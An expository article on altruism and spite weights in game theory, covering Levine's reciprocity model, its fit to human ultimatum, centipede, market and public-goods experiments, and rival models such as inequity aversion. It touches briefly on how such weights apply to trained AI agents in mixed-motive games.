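# Altruism and spite weights as a description of trained AI agents in mixed-motive games

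## Payoffs, rewards and the weight on another player's outcome

An altruism or spite weight is a number that describes how much one player in a game counts another player's gains and losses, compared with its own. A player with a positive weight will give up something to help the other, and one with a negative weight will do so to hurt the other. A weight of zero describes ordinary selfishness. Economists adopted these weights to explain experiments in which people gave money to strangers and, in other games, gave up money so that a stranger would not get it. AI agents now play many of the same games, so a weight can be calculated for them too, but it is less clear what that number would mean.

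### Games and social dilemmas

In game theory, a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution, is a combination in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy.

Players' interests coincide completely in some games, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, while in others, such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive games, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, quote his description of the players' relation as one "of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition". A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player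 can gain by defecting (serving its own interest at the group's expense), although all do better if all cooperate.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Two players who want only their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

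Most of the evidence about people comes from three other games. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum, such as $10, with a second player, who has to accept the split.

The ultimatum game starts with the same kind of proposal, but the second player may refuse it. After a refusal neither player gets anything.

In a public-goods game, each group member decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, gives the example of four students with $5 each and a pot that the experimenter doubles, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and $1.50 to the other three together.

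People don't play these games as selfish players would. Selfish players would contribute nothing to the pot, but Ledyard expects the four students to contribute between $8 and $12 of their $20. A selfish responder in the ultimatum game would accept any offer above zero. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) reports that proposers generally ask for only 50 to 60 per cent of the money, and that responders often refuse when a proposer asks for much more.

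### Payoff, utility and reward

A player may care about more than the money an experimenter hands over, and game theorists and experimenters use conflicting terms to distinguish the money from how the player values the outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses "payoff" or "utility" for the player's evaluation of a game's consequence, which may be a material prize. Ledyard distinguishes the payoff to a subject from the utility the subject gets from it, which may also depend on what others receive. Ledyard's usage is more convenient here, so a payoff is what the rules give a player, in money or points, before any concern for others is included. Utility is the quantity that the player acts as if it maximises.

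If the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma are utilities, they already express everything the players want, including any sympathy for each other, so adding a term for sympathy counts it twice. A prisoner's dilemma in utilities also does not require selfish players. Two fundraisers for different charities can face one even if neither has a selfish motive.

Trained agents have a third quantity, the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives this number after it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. McKee and colleagues explain that in the standard set-up, the agent's utility function is the reward that the environment provides. But designers can compute the reward however they like, for instance by mixing in other agents' payoffs. If an agent scores 3 points in a game and its partner scores 5, the agent's payoff is 3, but its reward is 8 if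 its designers train it on the team's total. An observer has to infer the agent's utility from its choices, which may fit neither number if training stopped early or the agent now faces a situation unlike the ones it trained on.

McKee and colleagues take a similar distinction from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. In this theory, people in a game turn a "given matrix" of payoffs into an "effective matrix" that reflects their feelings about who gets what, and they act on the effective matrix.

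### The linear weight

The simplest way to turn a given matrix into an effective one is to add the others' payoffs, multiplied by a constant β:

utility = own payoff + β × (sum of the others' payoffs)

A player with a β of 1/2 will spend up to 50 cents to get another player a dollar, and a player with a β of −1/2 will spend up to 50 cents to make another player lose a dollar. At β = 1 a player maximises the group's total payoff. At β = −1 in a two-player game, it maximises its lead over the other player.

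In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus a coefficient of sympathy times the other's. Levine, who cites Ledyard's survey for the linear form, also allowed the coefficient to be negative and made it depend partly on what each player believes about the other.

Contributions to a common pot suggest that β is positive, while rejected offers in the ultimatum game suggest that it is negative. To account for both, Levine supposed that β differs from person to person and that any group of subjects includes some people with a positive β and some with a negative one.

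A constant β predicts all-or-nothing choices. A dictator with a β below 1 keeps the whole $10, and one with a β above 1 gives it all away. In Ledyard's public-goods example, contributing a dollar costs the contributor 50 cents net and brings the others $1.50, so a student with a β above 1/3 would contribute all $5 and a student with a β below 1/3 would contribute nothing. Some students do one or the other, but Ledyard reports that others contribute an amount in between, which a constant β can explain only if it equals exactly 1/3. Levine defends linearity only as a convenient approximation for small sums and considers it unsuitable for large stakes.

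### The prisoner's dilemma with a weight

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 put the same weight β on the other's payoff. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5β and defecting yields 1 + β, so cooperating is better when β is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3β and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better when β is above 2/3. A player is indifferent at exactly 1/4 in the first case and exactly 2/3 in the second.

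The two thresholds divide the possible weights into three ranges, and the players in effect play a different game in each. The table shows a player's utility in each outcome for four values of β.

| β | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
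| 1/2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 4/5 | 5.4 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 | Cooperation always best |

When β is below 1/4, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it becomes Chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In two of its equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. In the third, both players randomise, and at β = 1/2 each cooperates with probability 2/3. So two players with identical and quite generous weights may still receive payoffs of 5 and 0. Above 2/3, cooperation is best whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

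These thresholds depend on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. If the lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but both thresholds move to 1/3 and the Chicken range disappears.

The example also shows that inferring β from a single choice requires knowing what the player expected the other to do. A player that cooperates has a β of at least 2/3 if it expected cooperation, but at least 1/4 if it expected defection. The inference is less reliable if the two players will meet again, since a selfish player may cooperate now to be treated well later.

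### Telling spite from selfishness

A negative β increases the gain from defecting. At β = 0, a player who defects gains 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. At β = −1/2, the gains are 3 and 3.5. A selfish player, a spiteful one and a mild altruist with a β of 1/5 all defect, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart using one-shot games with these payoffs, however many they play. To detect spite, the experimenter has to offer a choice in which harming the other player lowers one's own payoff.

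In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses $3 out of $10 gives up $3 to deprive the proposer of $7. Under the linear formula, this requires a β below −3/7, or about −0.43, while refusing $1 requires only a β below −1/9. Levine notes that responders reject many offers of 30 per cent or more, so some people must be very spiteful if β is the whole explanation. Retaliation for a stingy offer, or a dislike of unequal shares, could produce the same refusals.

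Some public-goods experiments provide another test by raising the return on contributions until contributing is the selfish choice. Ledyard discusses an experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi with groups of seven, in which each unit contributed paid about 1.4 units to every member, including the contributor. Holding back a unit therefore cost the subject about 0.4 units and the other six members about 8.4 in total. Subjects still held back about half of what they had. Citing this work, Palfrey and Prisbrey write in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* that subjects seem to give away money "just to be mean" at least as often as to be nice.

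Ledyard doubts that spite explains the withheld contributions. When Saijo and Yamaguchi gave subjects a more detailed table of payoffs, average contributions rose from about 50 to 72 per cent, which suggests mistakes and inattention more than spite. That still leaves over a quarter of the money withheld without explanation. The linear formula suggests why spite and carelessness are hard to separate here. When a player gives up so little of their own payoff to reduce another's, either a β of just −0.05 or a little carelessness is enough to make them withhold.

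The same difficulty arises with trained agents. In the two simulated environments that McKee and colleagues used, agents earn a point for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Ignoring any later effects of the shot, an agent with a β below −0.02 would fire whenever it could. Populations trained as selfish fired often enough at the start of training to push their scores below zero, then quickly learned to stop. A weight fitted to those first episodes would have indicated spite, but more likely the agents had not yet learned to play.

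### Comparable units

A weight on another player's payoff also assumes that units of that payoff can be compared with units of the player's own. The prisoner's dilemma itself does not require this comparison. The conditions that define it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) compare each player's payoffs only with that same player's payoffs in other outcomes, so multiplying one player's payoffs by ten does not change the dilemma.

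Once β enters, the scale of the second player's payoffs affects the first player's choice. If the second player's payoffs run from 0 to 50 while the first player's stay between 0 and 5, the first player's thresholds fall from 1/4 and 2/3 to 1/40 and 1/15. An altruist with a β of 1/10, which would always have defected before, would now always cooperate, even though its attitude is the same.

Edgeworth assumed as an axiom that one person's pleasure is commensurable with another's. Levine states that utility must be in the same units for all players and comparable between them, and meets this requirement by equating utility with the small sums of money at stake. β is then an exchange rate between one player's dollars and another's, and doesn't show whether a dollar does both players equal good.

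AI agents' payoffs are usually measured in points, and the designer of the environment sets the scale. If the rules treat all agents alike, one agent's points can be compared directly with another's, and β has a clear meaning. Otherwise, the analyst has to choose a conversion rate before calculating any weight, and the result depends on that choice. In groups of more than two, the weight also depends on whether it applies to the sum or the average of the others' payoffs. In Ledyard's four-person game, a β of 1/3 on the sum is equivalent to a weight of 1 on the average, so two studies could report very different numbers for the same behaviour.

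With the units settled, anyone can fit a β to an agent's choices, whatever produced them. The question is which of three cases holds for the agents that people actually train. The fitted β might correspond to something in the agent, either because its designers wrote such a weight into its reward or because training left it with something that works like one. It might only be a useful short description that predicts what the agent will do in the next game. Or it might mislead, by fitting the agent's choices in one game and failing to predict them in the next.

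## Levine's model and how well it fits human play

We can test whether a weight does more than summarize past choices by estimating it in one game and using it to predict play in another. Levine did this with people, using the ultimatum game to estimate how altruism and spite vary in a population. He then applied the estimates to the centipede game, where the stakes grow as play continues, and to a public goods game. A constant weight β did not fit the ultimatum game results, so in his model a player's weight also depends on the kind of opponent they think they face.

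### The formula

Each player i has a disposition a_i, a fixed number between −1 and 1, and acts to maximise

utility of i = payoff of i + sum over all other players j of β_ij × payoff of j

where β_ij = (a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ)

The reciprocity parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all players. When λ = 0, the weight equals the player's own disposition, regardless of the other player's. When λ = 1, it is the average of the two dispositions, and in between, the player's own disposition counts for more. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight between −1 and 1, so no player values another's dollar as much as their own.

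Suppose λ is 0.5 and a mildly altruistic player has a disposition of 0.3. This player puts a weight of 0.3 on the payoff of someone with the same disposition, and a weight of −0.1 on the payoff of someone with a disposition of −0.9. The player is therefore altruistic towards the first person and slightly spiteful towards the second.

Players know their own dispositions but not each other's. They also know how dispositions are distributed in the population they all come from, and they revise their beliefs about one another as they play. This is a Bayesian game, and Levine solves it with sequential equilibrium, a standard concept in which each player does what is best at every point given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other players' strategies by the rules of probability.

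In Levine's model, an action can change how others regard a player only by revealing that player's disposition. A responder who hears a greedy demand concludes that the proposer is probably spiteful, and so puts a lower weight on the proposer's money. If the responder had already known the proposer's disposition, the demand would not change the weight. Levine's players care whether their opponents are nice people, rather than whether they have played fairly, as in models of fairness such as Matthew Rabin's.

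### Three types of player in the ultimatum game

The bargaining data come from *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991). The subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents. Levine used only the tenth round because he wanted to explain what people do once they have learned the game. He scaled all the sums to $10 and pooled the four countries, although demands were generally $5 in the United States and $6 in Israel, a difference his theory does not explain.

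He then sorted the 130 demands into three groups. The last group in the table includes everything from $6.75 to $9.

| Amount the proposer demands | Number of demands | Share of proposers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 37 | 28% | 37 (100%) |
| About $6 | 67 | 52% | 55 (82%) |
| About $7 or more | 26 | 20% | 17 (65%) |

The first row fits the model regardless of the players' dispositions. Since every weight is above −1, a responder who receives at least as much as the proposer always gains by accepting. A proposer who knows this has no reason to demand less than $5, and only one proposer did, demanding $4.75.

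To explain the other rows, Levine supposed that the population contains three types, which he called altruistic, normal and spiteful, and that they demand $5, $6 and $7 respectively. Their shares are then 28, 52 and 20 per cent. Responders come from the same population as proposers, so the same shares must also explain the refusals. If only the spiteful type refuses a $6 demand, 80 per cent of responders accept it, close to the 82 per cent who did. The $7 demand was accepted by 65 per cent of responders, which is more than the altruists alone (28 per cent) but fewer than the altruists and normal players together (80 per cent). Some normal players must therefore accept it and others refuse, which makes sense only if the normal type is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

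### Why a constant weight fails

This indifference rules out λ = 0, at least in the three-type model. A normal player with a constant weight can be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand only if that weight is −3/7, or about −0.43, the threshold already calculated for refusing $3 out of $10.

The same person, acting as proposer, is supposed to demand $6. With a weight of −3/7, however, the two demands are worth

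$6 demand: 0.80 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = $3.43

$7 demand: 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = $3.71

At these acceptance rates, a proposer with a constant weight prefers demanding $6 to demanding $7 only if the weight is above −0.2, and prefers $6 to $5 only if it is below −0.11. A player spiteful enough to hesitate over an offer of $3 would therefore demand $7. A purely selfish proposer would demand $5, because that demand is certain to be accepted, so a modest demand is not evidence of kindness. A constant weight cannot explain why people who make fairly modest demands refuse offers only somewhat worse than the ones they make.

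With a positive λ, the normal player's weight can differ between the two roles. A responder facing a $7 demand knows that the proposer is spiteful and lowers the weight. A proposer gets money only if the responder accepts, and the people who accept are the nicer ones. At the values Levine settled on, the normal player's weight is about −0.43 towards someone who demands $7 and about −0.16 towards someone who accepts a $6 demand. The −0.16 weight is within the narrow range in which $6 is the best demand.

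The numerical case against λ = 0 is weaker than the proof makes it look, because it depends on 17 acceptances out of 26. If two of those 17 responders had refused, the acceptance rate would have been 58 per cent and a $7 demand would have been worth $3.30 to the normal player, less than the $6 demand. The acceptances are also erratic, since responders accepted eight of the ten demands for exactly $7 but only one of the five for $6.75. Levine tried several other distributions of dispositions with λ at 0 and found none that worked, though he was fitting them to the same small sample.

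### The estimates

This equilibrium requires λ to be between 0.22 and 0.58, the normal type's disposition to be between −0.30 and −0.10, and the spiteful type's to be between −1 and −0.73. The combinations Levine found to work fall within narrower ranges, with λ between 0.35 and 0.49, the normal type between −0.27 and −0.20, and the spiteful type at about −0.9. The ultimatum game barely constrains the altruists' disposition, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

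From these possibilities, Levine "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a λ of 0.45 and dispositions of −0.9 for the spiteful type and −0.22 for the normal type. He later used a different game to set the altruistic type at 0.29. The formula then gives the weights below. The last column is for a stranger of unknown type, whose expected disposition is the population average of −0.21.

| Player | Towards an altruistic player | Towards a normal player | Towards a spiteful player | Towards a stranger |
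|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (28%) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Normal (52%) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Spiteful (20%) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 | −0.69 |

The "normal" type is nearly selfish towards an altruist and quite spiteful towards anyone else. The normal and spiteful types together make up 72 per cent of the population, and all of them would pay something to make a stranger poorer. Levine found only the large group at −0.9 really surprising in this distribution.

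Even with all these numbers fixed, the model doesn't predict a single outcome for the ultimatum game. Levine shows that it also has equilibria in which all proposers demand $7, or all demand $8, and only the spiteful type refuses. He rules out uniform demands of $5, $6, $9 and $10. The estimates are therefore compatible with how these subjects behaved, but they would not have been enough to predict that behaviour in advance.

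### The centipede game

Levine admits that up to this point he had "merely fit parameters to observations". To test the model properly, he needed another game, and he chose the one in McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Two players take turns at a pile of money. On each turn, a player can take 80 per cent of the pile, which leaves the other player 20 per cent and ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pile. In the version Levine analysed, each player has two turns, and the pile starts at 50 cents. If both players pass every time, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60.

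Two selfish players who know each other to be selfish would end the game on the first turn. Player 2 would take on the last turn, since $3.20 is more than $1.60. Player 1, foreseeing this, would take on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. But according to EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics, the first player took on the first turn in only 7 per cent of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games, and in 15 per cent of games with higher payoffs.

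Levine used data from the last five of ten rounds. He kept λ, the shares of the three types and two of the three dispositions from the ultimatum game, and used player 2's last turn to estimate the altruists' disposition, a. He inferred that only altruists pass on player 1's second turn, so player 2 then knows that player 1 is an altruist. An altruistic player 2 therefore has a weight equal to a. For this player, taking is worth 3.20 + 0.80a and passing is worth 1.60 + 6.40a. Only 18 per cent of the players who reached this turn passed, which is less than the share of altruists among them, so Levine treated the altruists as indifferent. Setting the two expressions equal gives a = 2/7, or about 0.29.

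That left three earlier decisions for the model to predict, with no parameters to adjust. The table compares the share of players who passed with the share the model predicts, and with the best choice for a selfish player who knows how often others pass.

| Decision | Mover's and other player's payoffs from taking | Players who passed | Levine's model | Best selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
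| Player 1, first turn | $0.40 and $0.10 | 92% | 100% | Pass |
| Player 2, first turn | $0.80 and $0.20 | 51% | 80% | Pass |
| Player 1, second turn | $1.60 and $0.40 | 25% | 28% | Pass |
| Player 2, second turn | $3.20 and $0.80 | 18% | Used to set a | Take |

The last column shows a weakness in the usual selfish explanation. Because 18 per cent of players give money away at the end, a selfish player 1 should always pass. At player 1's second turn, passing is worth $1.80 on average and taking is worth $1.60, yet three-quarters of players took. Levine's model explains this with spite, since passing will probably give $3.20 to an opponent the normal player would rather see do badly. For a normal player 1, the utility of taking is $1.55 and the utility of passing is $1.40.

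The model's clearest error is at player 2's first turn. It implies that normal players pass, so four players in five should pass, but only about half did. This is a small error by Levine's measure of fit, which is the utility a player loses by departing from the theory's best choice, because a normal player who takes here loses only 9 cents. He puts the average loss per player per game at about 1.5 cents for his model and 14.5 cents for the selfish one, though the individual losses he lists for his own model add up to about 2.2 cents. His model still does far better than the selfish one, but when two options are close in value, the loss can be small even if the model predicts people's choices poorly.

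McKelvey and Palfrey had already explained their data with much less altruism. If players believe there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist, even selfish players have a reason to pass early, and they take more often as the pile grows. Levine's contribution was to use a distribution from another game instead of choosing one to fit this game.

Some passing probably has nothing to do with concern for others. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* describes a version where the total stays the same however long the game lasts. A dollar given up then brings the other player at most a dollar, so nobody with a weight below 1 should give any up, and the equilibrium outcome is also the fair one. Subjects still often failed to choose that outcome. If people pass by mistake or out of confusion in this game, some presumably do so in the standard game, where the total grows,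 and a model that doesn't allow for mistakes would count them as altruists.

### A market in which the weights drop out

The selfish model predicts behaviour in markets very well, which is puzzling if a fifth of people are as spiteful as Levine estimates. Roth and colleagues had run a market alongside their bargaining experiment, under very similar conditions. Nine buyers each made an offer for an object worth $10 to any of them and nothing to the seller. The seller could accept the highest offer, and a lottery settled ties. Selfish buyers should bid the price up to $9.95 or $10, and by the seventh round the price had reached that level in every session in all four countries. Bargaining differed from the selfish prediction in each of those countries.

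Levine's explanation is that a buyer in this market cannot help or hurt anyone without an equal and opposite effect on themselves. Take a buyer who offers x and wins with probability p. Winning gives the buyer 10 − x and the seller x. If the buyer loses, another buyer makes the purchase, and that buyer and the seller share $10 between them. With a weight of β on everyone else, the buyer's expected utility is

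p × (10 − x + βx) + (1 − p) × 10β = 10β + (1 − β) × p(10 − x)

The first term on the right does not depend on the offer, and 1 − β is positive for every player in the model. The buyer therefore chooses x to maximise p(10 − x), as a selfish buyer would. A spiteful buyer cannot stop the sale by bidding low, and an altruistic buyer who lets someone else win gives others only as much as the buyer loses. The seller's disposition makes no difference either, because any seller with a weight above −1 accepts an offer of $5 or more.

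The argument holds only if a sale takes place whatever the buyer does and the other buyers' offers don't depend on their dispositions. Levine shows that such equilibria exist, but not that they are the only ones. When both conditions hold, an observer can't learn anything about β from a buyer's offers. A weight of zero would fit the market data as well as any other weight, but it would give wrong predictions about how the same people bargain.

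### Contributions to a common pot

In a public-goods game, by contrast, players can give others much more than they give up. Levine took his data from *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988). Isaac and Walker varied the group size, n, and the return, γ, that every member receives from each token contributed. They concluded that larger groups do worse when the return falls as the group grows.

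A contributed token costs its owner 1 − γ and brings the other members (n − 1)γ in total. A player who knows nothing about the others expects them to have the average disposition â, which is −0.21. Contributing is worthwhile if the player's own disposition is at least

a* = (1 − γ)(1 + λ) / ((n − 1)γ) − λâ

Levine's printed cut-offs match only the first part of this formula. He seems to have left out the term −λâ, which adds about 0.09 to every cut-off because â is negative. The table shows the cut-offs with and without this term. It also compares the contributions that Isaac and Walker's subjects made in the final round with those the model implies if all altruists have a disposition of 0.29.

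| Return γ | Group size | Cut-off as printed | Cut-off from the formula | Implied contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 28% | 24% |

The correction does not change the implied contributions, since 0.29 is on the same side of each cut-off in both versions. But it makes the fit more fragile. In groups of four with a return of 0.75, the altruists now exceed the cut-off by 0.03 instead of 0.12, and the people who account for the 7 per cent in the second row need a disposition of at least 0.47.

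To account for that 7 per cent, Levine had split the altruists into three groups, making up 4, 17 and 7 per cent of the population. He set each group's disposition above one of the cut-offs by the same margin, 0.073, which kept the altruists' average at 0.29. With the corrected cut-offs, the margin needed to keep that average is about zero, so each group would be on the edge of not contributing in one of the treatments. The contribution data are therefore only just compatible with the estimate of 0.29.

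The omitted term also matters for large groups. Without it, the cut-off falls towards zero as the group grows, so anyone even slightly altruistic contributes once the group is large enough. The term keeps the cut-off at 0.09 or above. A player with a disposition of 0.05, for example, puts a negative weight on strangers because the average stranger is spiteful, so the more strangers a contribution would benefit, the less that player wants to make it.

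Later evidence on group size fits the model quite well. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* summarises a 1994 experiment in which Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams used groups of up to 100. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to full provision than groups of 4 and 10, while at 0.75 group size made no significant difference. In the model, the corrected cut-off at the lower return drops from 0.47 in a group of 10 to 0.18 in a group of 40, so altruists with a weight of 0.29 would start to contribute. At the higher return they already contribute in groups of 4, so the model predicts no further change as groups grow.

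The model fits individual contributions less well than total contributions. Most of Isaac and Walker's contributors gave some of their tokens and kept the rest, which people with linear utility would do only if they were exactly indifferent between giving and keeping. The percentages in the table are total contributions, expressed as the share of people who would have produced them by giving everything. Levine explains the partial contributions by arguing that people close to indifference choose more or less at random. He also points out that these subjects played repeatedly in the same groups, so they may have learned about one another in ways that his one-shot analysis leaves out.

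### Dictators who give

Because every weight is below 1, the model predicts that no one will give anything away in the dictator game, but some people do. Levine suggests that they may be very altruistic people who are nearly indifferent between giving and keeping the money, and so choose at random. He also notes that he knew of no dictator experiment in which subjects had played enough rounds to gain experience.

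Levine's first suggestion does not fit his own estimates. An altruist with a disposition of 0.29 puts a weight of only 0.13 on a stranger, so giving away a dollar leaves that person worse off by the equivalent of 87 cents, which is far from indifference. Levine also concedes that the giving in dictator games is evidence for a utility that is not linear in money, of the kind James Andreoni and John Miller had proposed.

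### Spite without provocation

The estimates imply a good deal of spite towards strangers who have done nothing wrong, but the evidence is mostly against this. Levine cites a public-goods experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin in which subjects could harm the others as well as help them. Very few harmed anyone, and subjects gave less than in Isaac and Walker's experiment.

Levine considers whether spite might be competitiveness, a wish to outdo opponents. A competitive player would care about the average or highest of the opponents' payoffs instead of the total, and so would do less harm in a group of four than in a pair. But even after he divides the spite coefficients by the number of opponents, the model predicts more harm than Van Huyck and colleagues observed. The remaining difference is that their subjects played only once and could not react to what others had done. Levine takes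 this as evidence that people retaliate against bad treatment itself, and not only against the disposition it reveals. His formula accounts only for responses to disposition.

A second experiment raises the same problem more sharply than Levine acknowledges. Palfrey and Prisbrey gave each member of a four-person group a token worth a random amount between 1 and 20 units if kept. A contributed token paid a fixed amount, such as 3 or 15 units, to every member. Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that people give for the "warm glow" of giving, regardless of how much others benefit. Levine replied by sorting the choices by cost. When contributing cost a player 5 units, nobody contributed if the fixed payment was 3, but 60 per cent did if it was 15. The benefit to others clearly affected what people did, as it would if they put weight on others' payoffs.

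The same figures are hard to reconcile with his distribution. When a token was worth exactly as much to its owner as the fixed payment, contributing it cost nothing and gave the other three members 9 or 45 units between them. His distribution implies that normal and spiteful players would keep such a token to deprive the others, and that only the altruists, 28 per cent of players, would contribute it. In fact, players contributed 88 per cent of the time when the payment was 3 and 86 per cent when it was 15. Palfrey and Prisbrey report only sparse evidence of spite. These figures would be much less surprising if most people were selfish or mildly kind towards strangers and turned hostile only after a greedy demand.

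Levine proposed a direct test, which he said nobody had yet carried out. An experimenter offers one person the chance to pay a modest sum to make a stranger lose money. The stranger makes no move before or after. According to the theory, at least 20 per cent of people should accept. With the working values, the spiteful type would pay up to 69 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar and the normal type up to 22 cents, so 72 per cent of people should accept at a price of 20 cents.

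He also suggested giving people the responder's choice from the ultimatum game without a proposer. If nobody has made a greedy demand, a $7 to $3 split no longer signals that the other person is spiteful, and a normal player's weight returns from −0.43 to −0.22. That player should accept the $3, so the refusal rate should fall from 35 per cent to 20 per cent. At a $6 to $4 split, only the spiteful type refuses with or without a proposer, so the rate should stay at 20 per cent. If refusals disappeared altogether without a proposer, retaliation would better explain the refusals in the ultimatum game.

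A third design would give the money that players turn down to another subject who takes no other part. In the usual experiments, this money goes back to the experimenter, and Levine assumes that subjects put no weight on the experimenter's gain. Under the new design, refusing a $7 demand would give $10 to a stranger, which is worth about −$2.20 to a normal player and −$6.90 to a spiteful one. Both types would do better to accept. The model therefore implies that nobody would refuse demands of $6 or $7, even though the proposer would be just as greedy as before.

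## Other explanations of giving and harming in experiments with people

With Levine's reciprocity parameter, the same person can be kind to one stranger and spiteful to another. In rival models, this switch depends on other things, such as which player is richer or what the other player meant to do. In two-player games, most of these models also amount to a weight on the other player's payoff, but the weight changes under different conditions. Experimenters can therefore tell the models apart by offering people a pair of options for which the models predict different choices.

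### Dislike of unequal payoffs

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal payoffs whether they are behind or ahead, an idea known as inequity aversion. Designers have since built the same idea into some learning agents. For two players, the formula that Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, set out is

when behind: utility = own payoff − e × (other's payoff − own payoff)

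when ahead: utility = own payoff − g × (own payoff − other's payoff)

Here e measures the dislike of being behind and g the dislike of being ahead, with g no larger than e. Rearranging the terms gives a weight β of −e/(1 + e) when behind and g/(1 − g) when ahead. Someone with an e of 1/2 and a g of 1/4 has a β of −1/3 towards richer people and 1/3 towards poorer ones. In Levine's model, the weight does not depend on who is richer.

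Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, ran a dictator game that distinguishes inequity aversion from a constant altruism weight β. Both players started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the dictator sent. Any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient, so an inequity-averse dictator would send nothing, while one with a constant β above 1/3 would send everything. Of the 30 dictators, 19 sent something, which counts against inequity aversion. Levine's estimates don't explain these gifts either, because even his altruists put a weight of only 0.13 on a stranger's payoff.

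A second experiment fits neither model well. John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe changed the ultimatum game so that refusing an offer triggered a payment to a third person. Refusing could then increase inequality, yet the refusal rate did not depend significantly on the size of the payment. Levine had proposed a similar design, and his estimates imply that larger payments would reduce refusals.

### Concern for the total and for the worst-off

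Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, suggest that people want to raise everyone's payoff, and especially the lowest one:

utility = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × [d × lowest payoff + (1 − d) × sum of all payoffs]

Both k and d lie between 0 and 1. With two players, β is k(1 − d) for a player who is behind and k/(1 − kd) for one who is ahead. The second value is larger and neither is negative, so this formula alone cannot explain why anyone refuses an ultimatum offer.

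Charness and Rabin asked subjects to choose between 400 units for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. About half gave up the 25 units. Inequity-averse subjects would not do this, and under Levine's estimates only the altruists, 28 per cent of people, would. When the generous option did not reduce their own payoff, 69 per cent of subjects chose it. Levine's estimates again imply 28 per cent, because everyone else would prefer the other player to have less.

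Larger groups allow a stricter test of Levine's formula, which gives all strangers the same weight and so counts only the sum of their payoffs. Cox and Sadiraj had dictators choose among three divisions of money for a group of four. In one experiment, the dictator's payoff and the group total were the same in all three divisions, but the lowest payoff varied. Only 2 of 32 dictators picked the division that gave the worst-off person the most.

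In another experiment, the dictator's payoff and the lowest payoff were the same in every option, while the total varied. A dictator who put a positive weight on the sum should have picked the highest total, and one who put a negative weight on it should have picked the lowest. Five of 33 dictators chose the highest and five chose the lowest. The other 23 chose the middle option, which a weight on the sum can explain only if it is zero and the dictator is indifferent. These results are evidence against both formulas and suggest that people care how money is divided among the others in ways that neither formula describes.

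### Curved preferences for giving

A linear weight also implies that dictators give all or nothing. James Andreoni and John Miller instead used a curved utility function:

utility = [(1 − a) × own payoff^ρ + a × other's payoff^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is the linear model with a β of a/(1 − a). When ρ is lower, another dollar for the recipient counts for less the more the recipient already has. As ρ approaches 0, the dictator spends a fixed share of the budget on the recipient. With an a of 0.2, the dictator gives away $2 of $10, whether each dollar given is worth one dollar or three to the recipient. In the linear model, a dictator with the same a has a β of 1/4 and gives nothing in either case, but gives everything once each dollar given is worth more than four dollars to the recipient.

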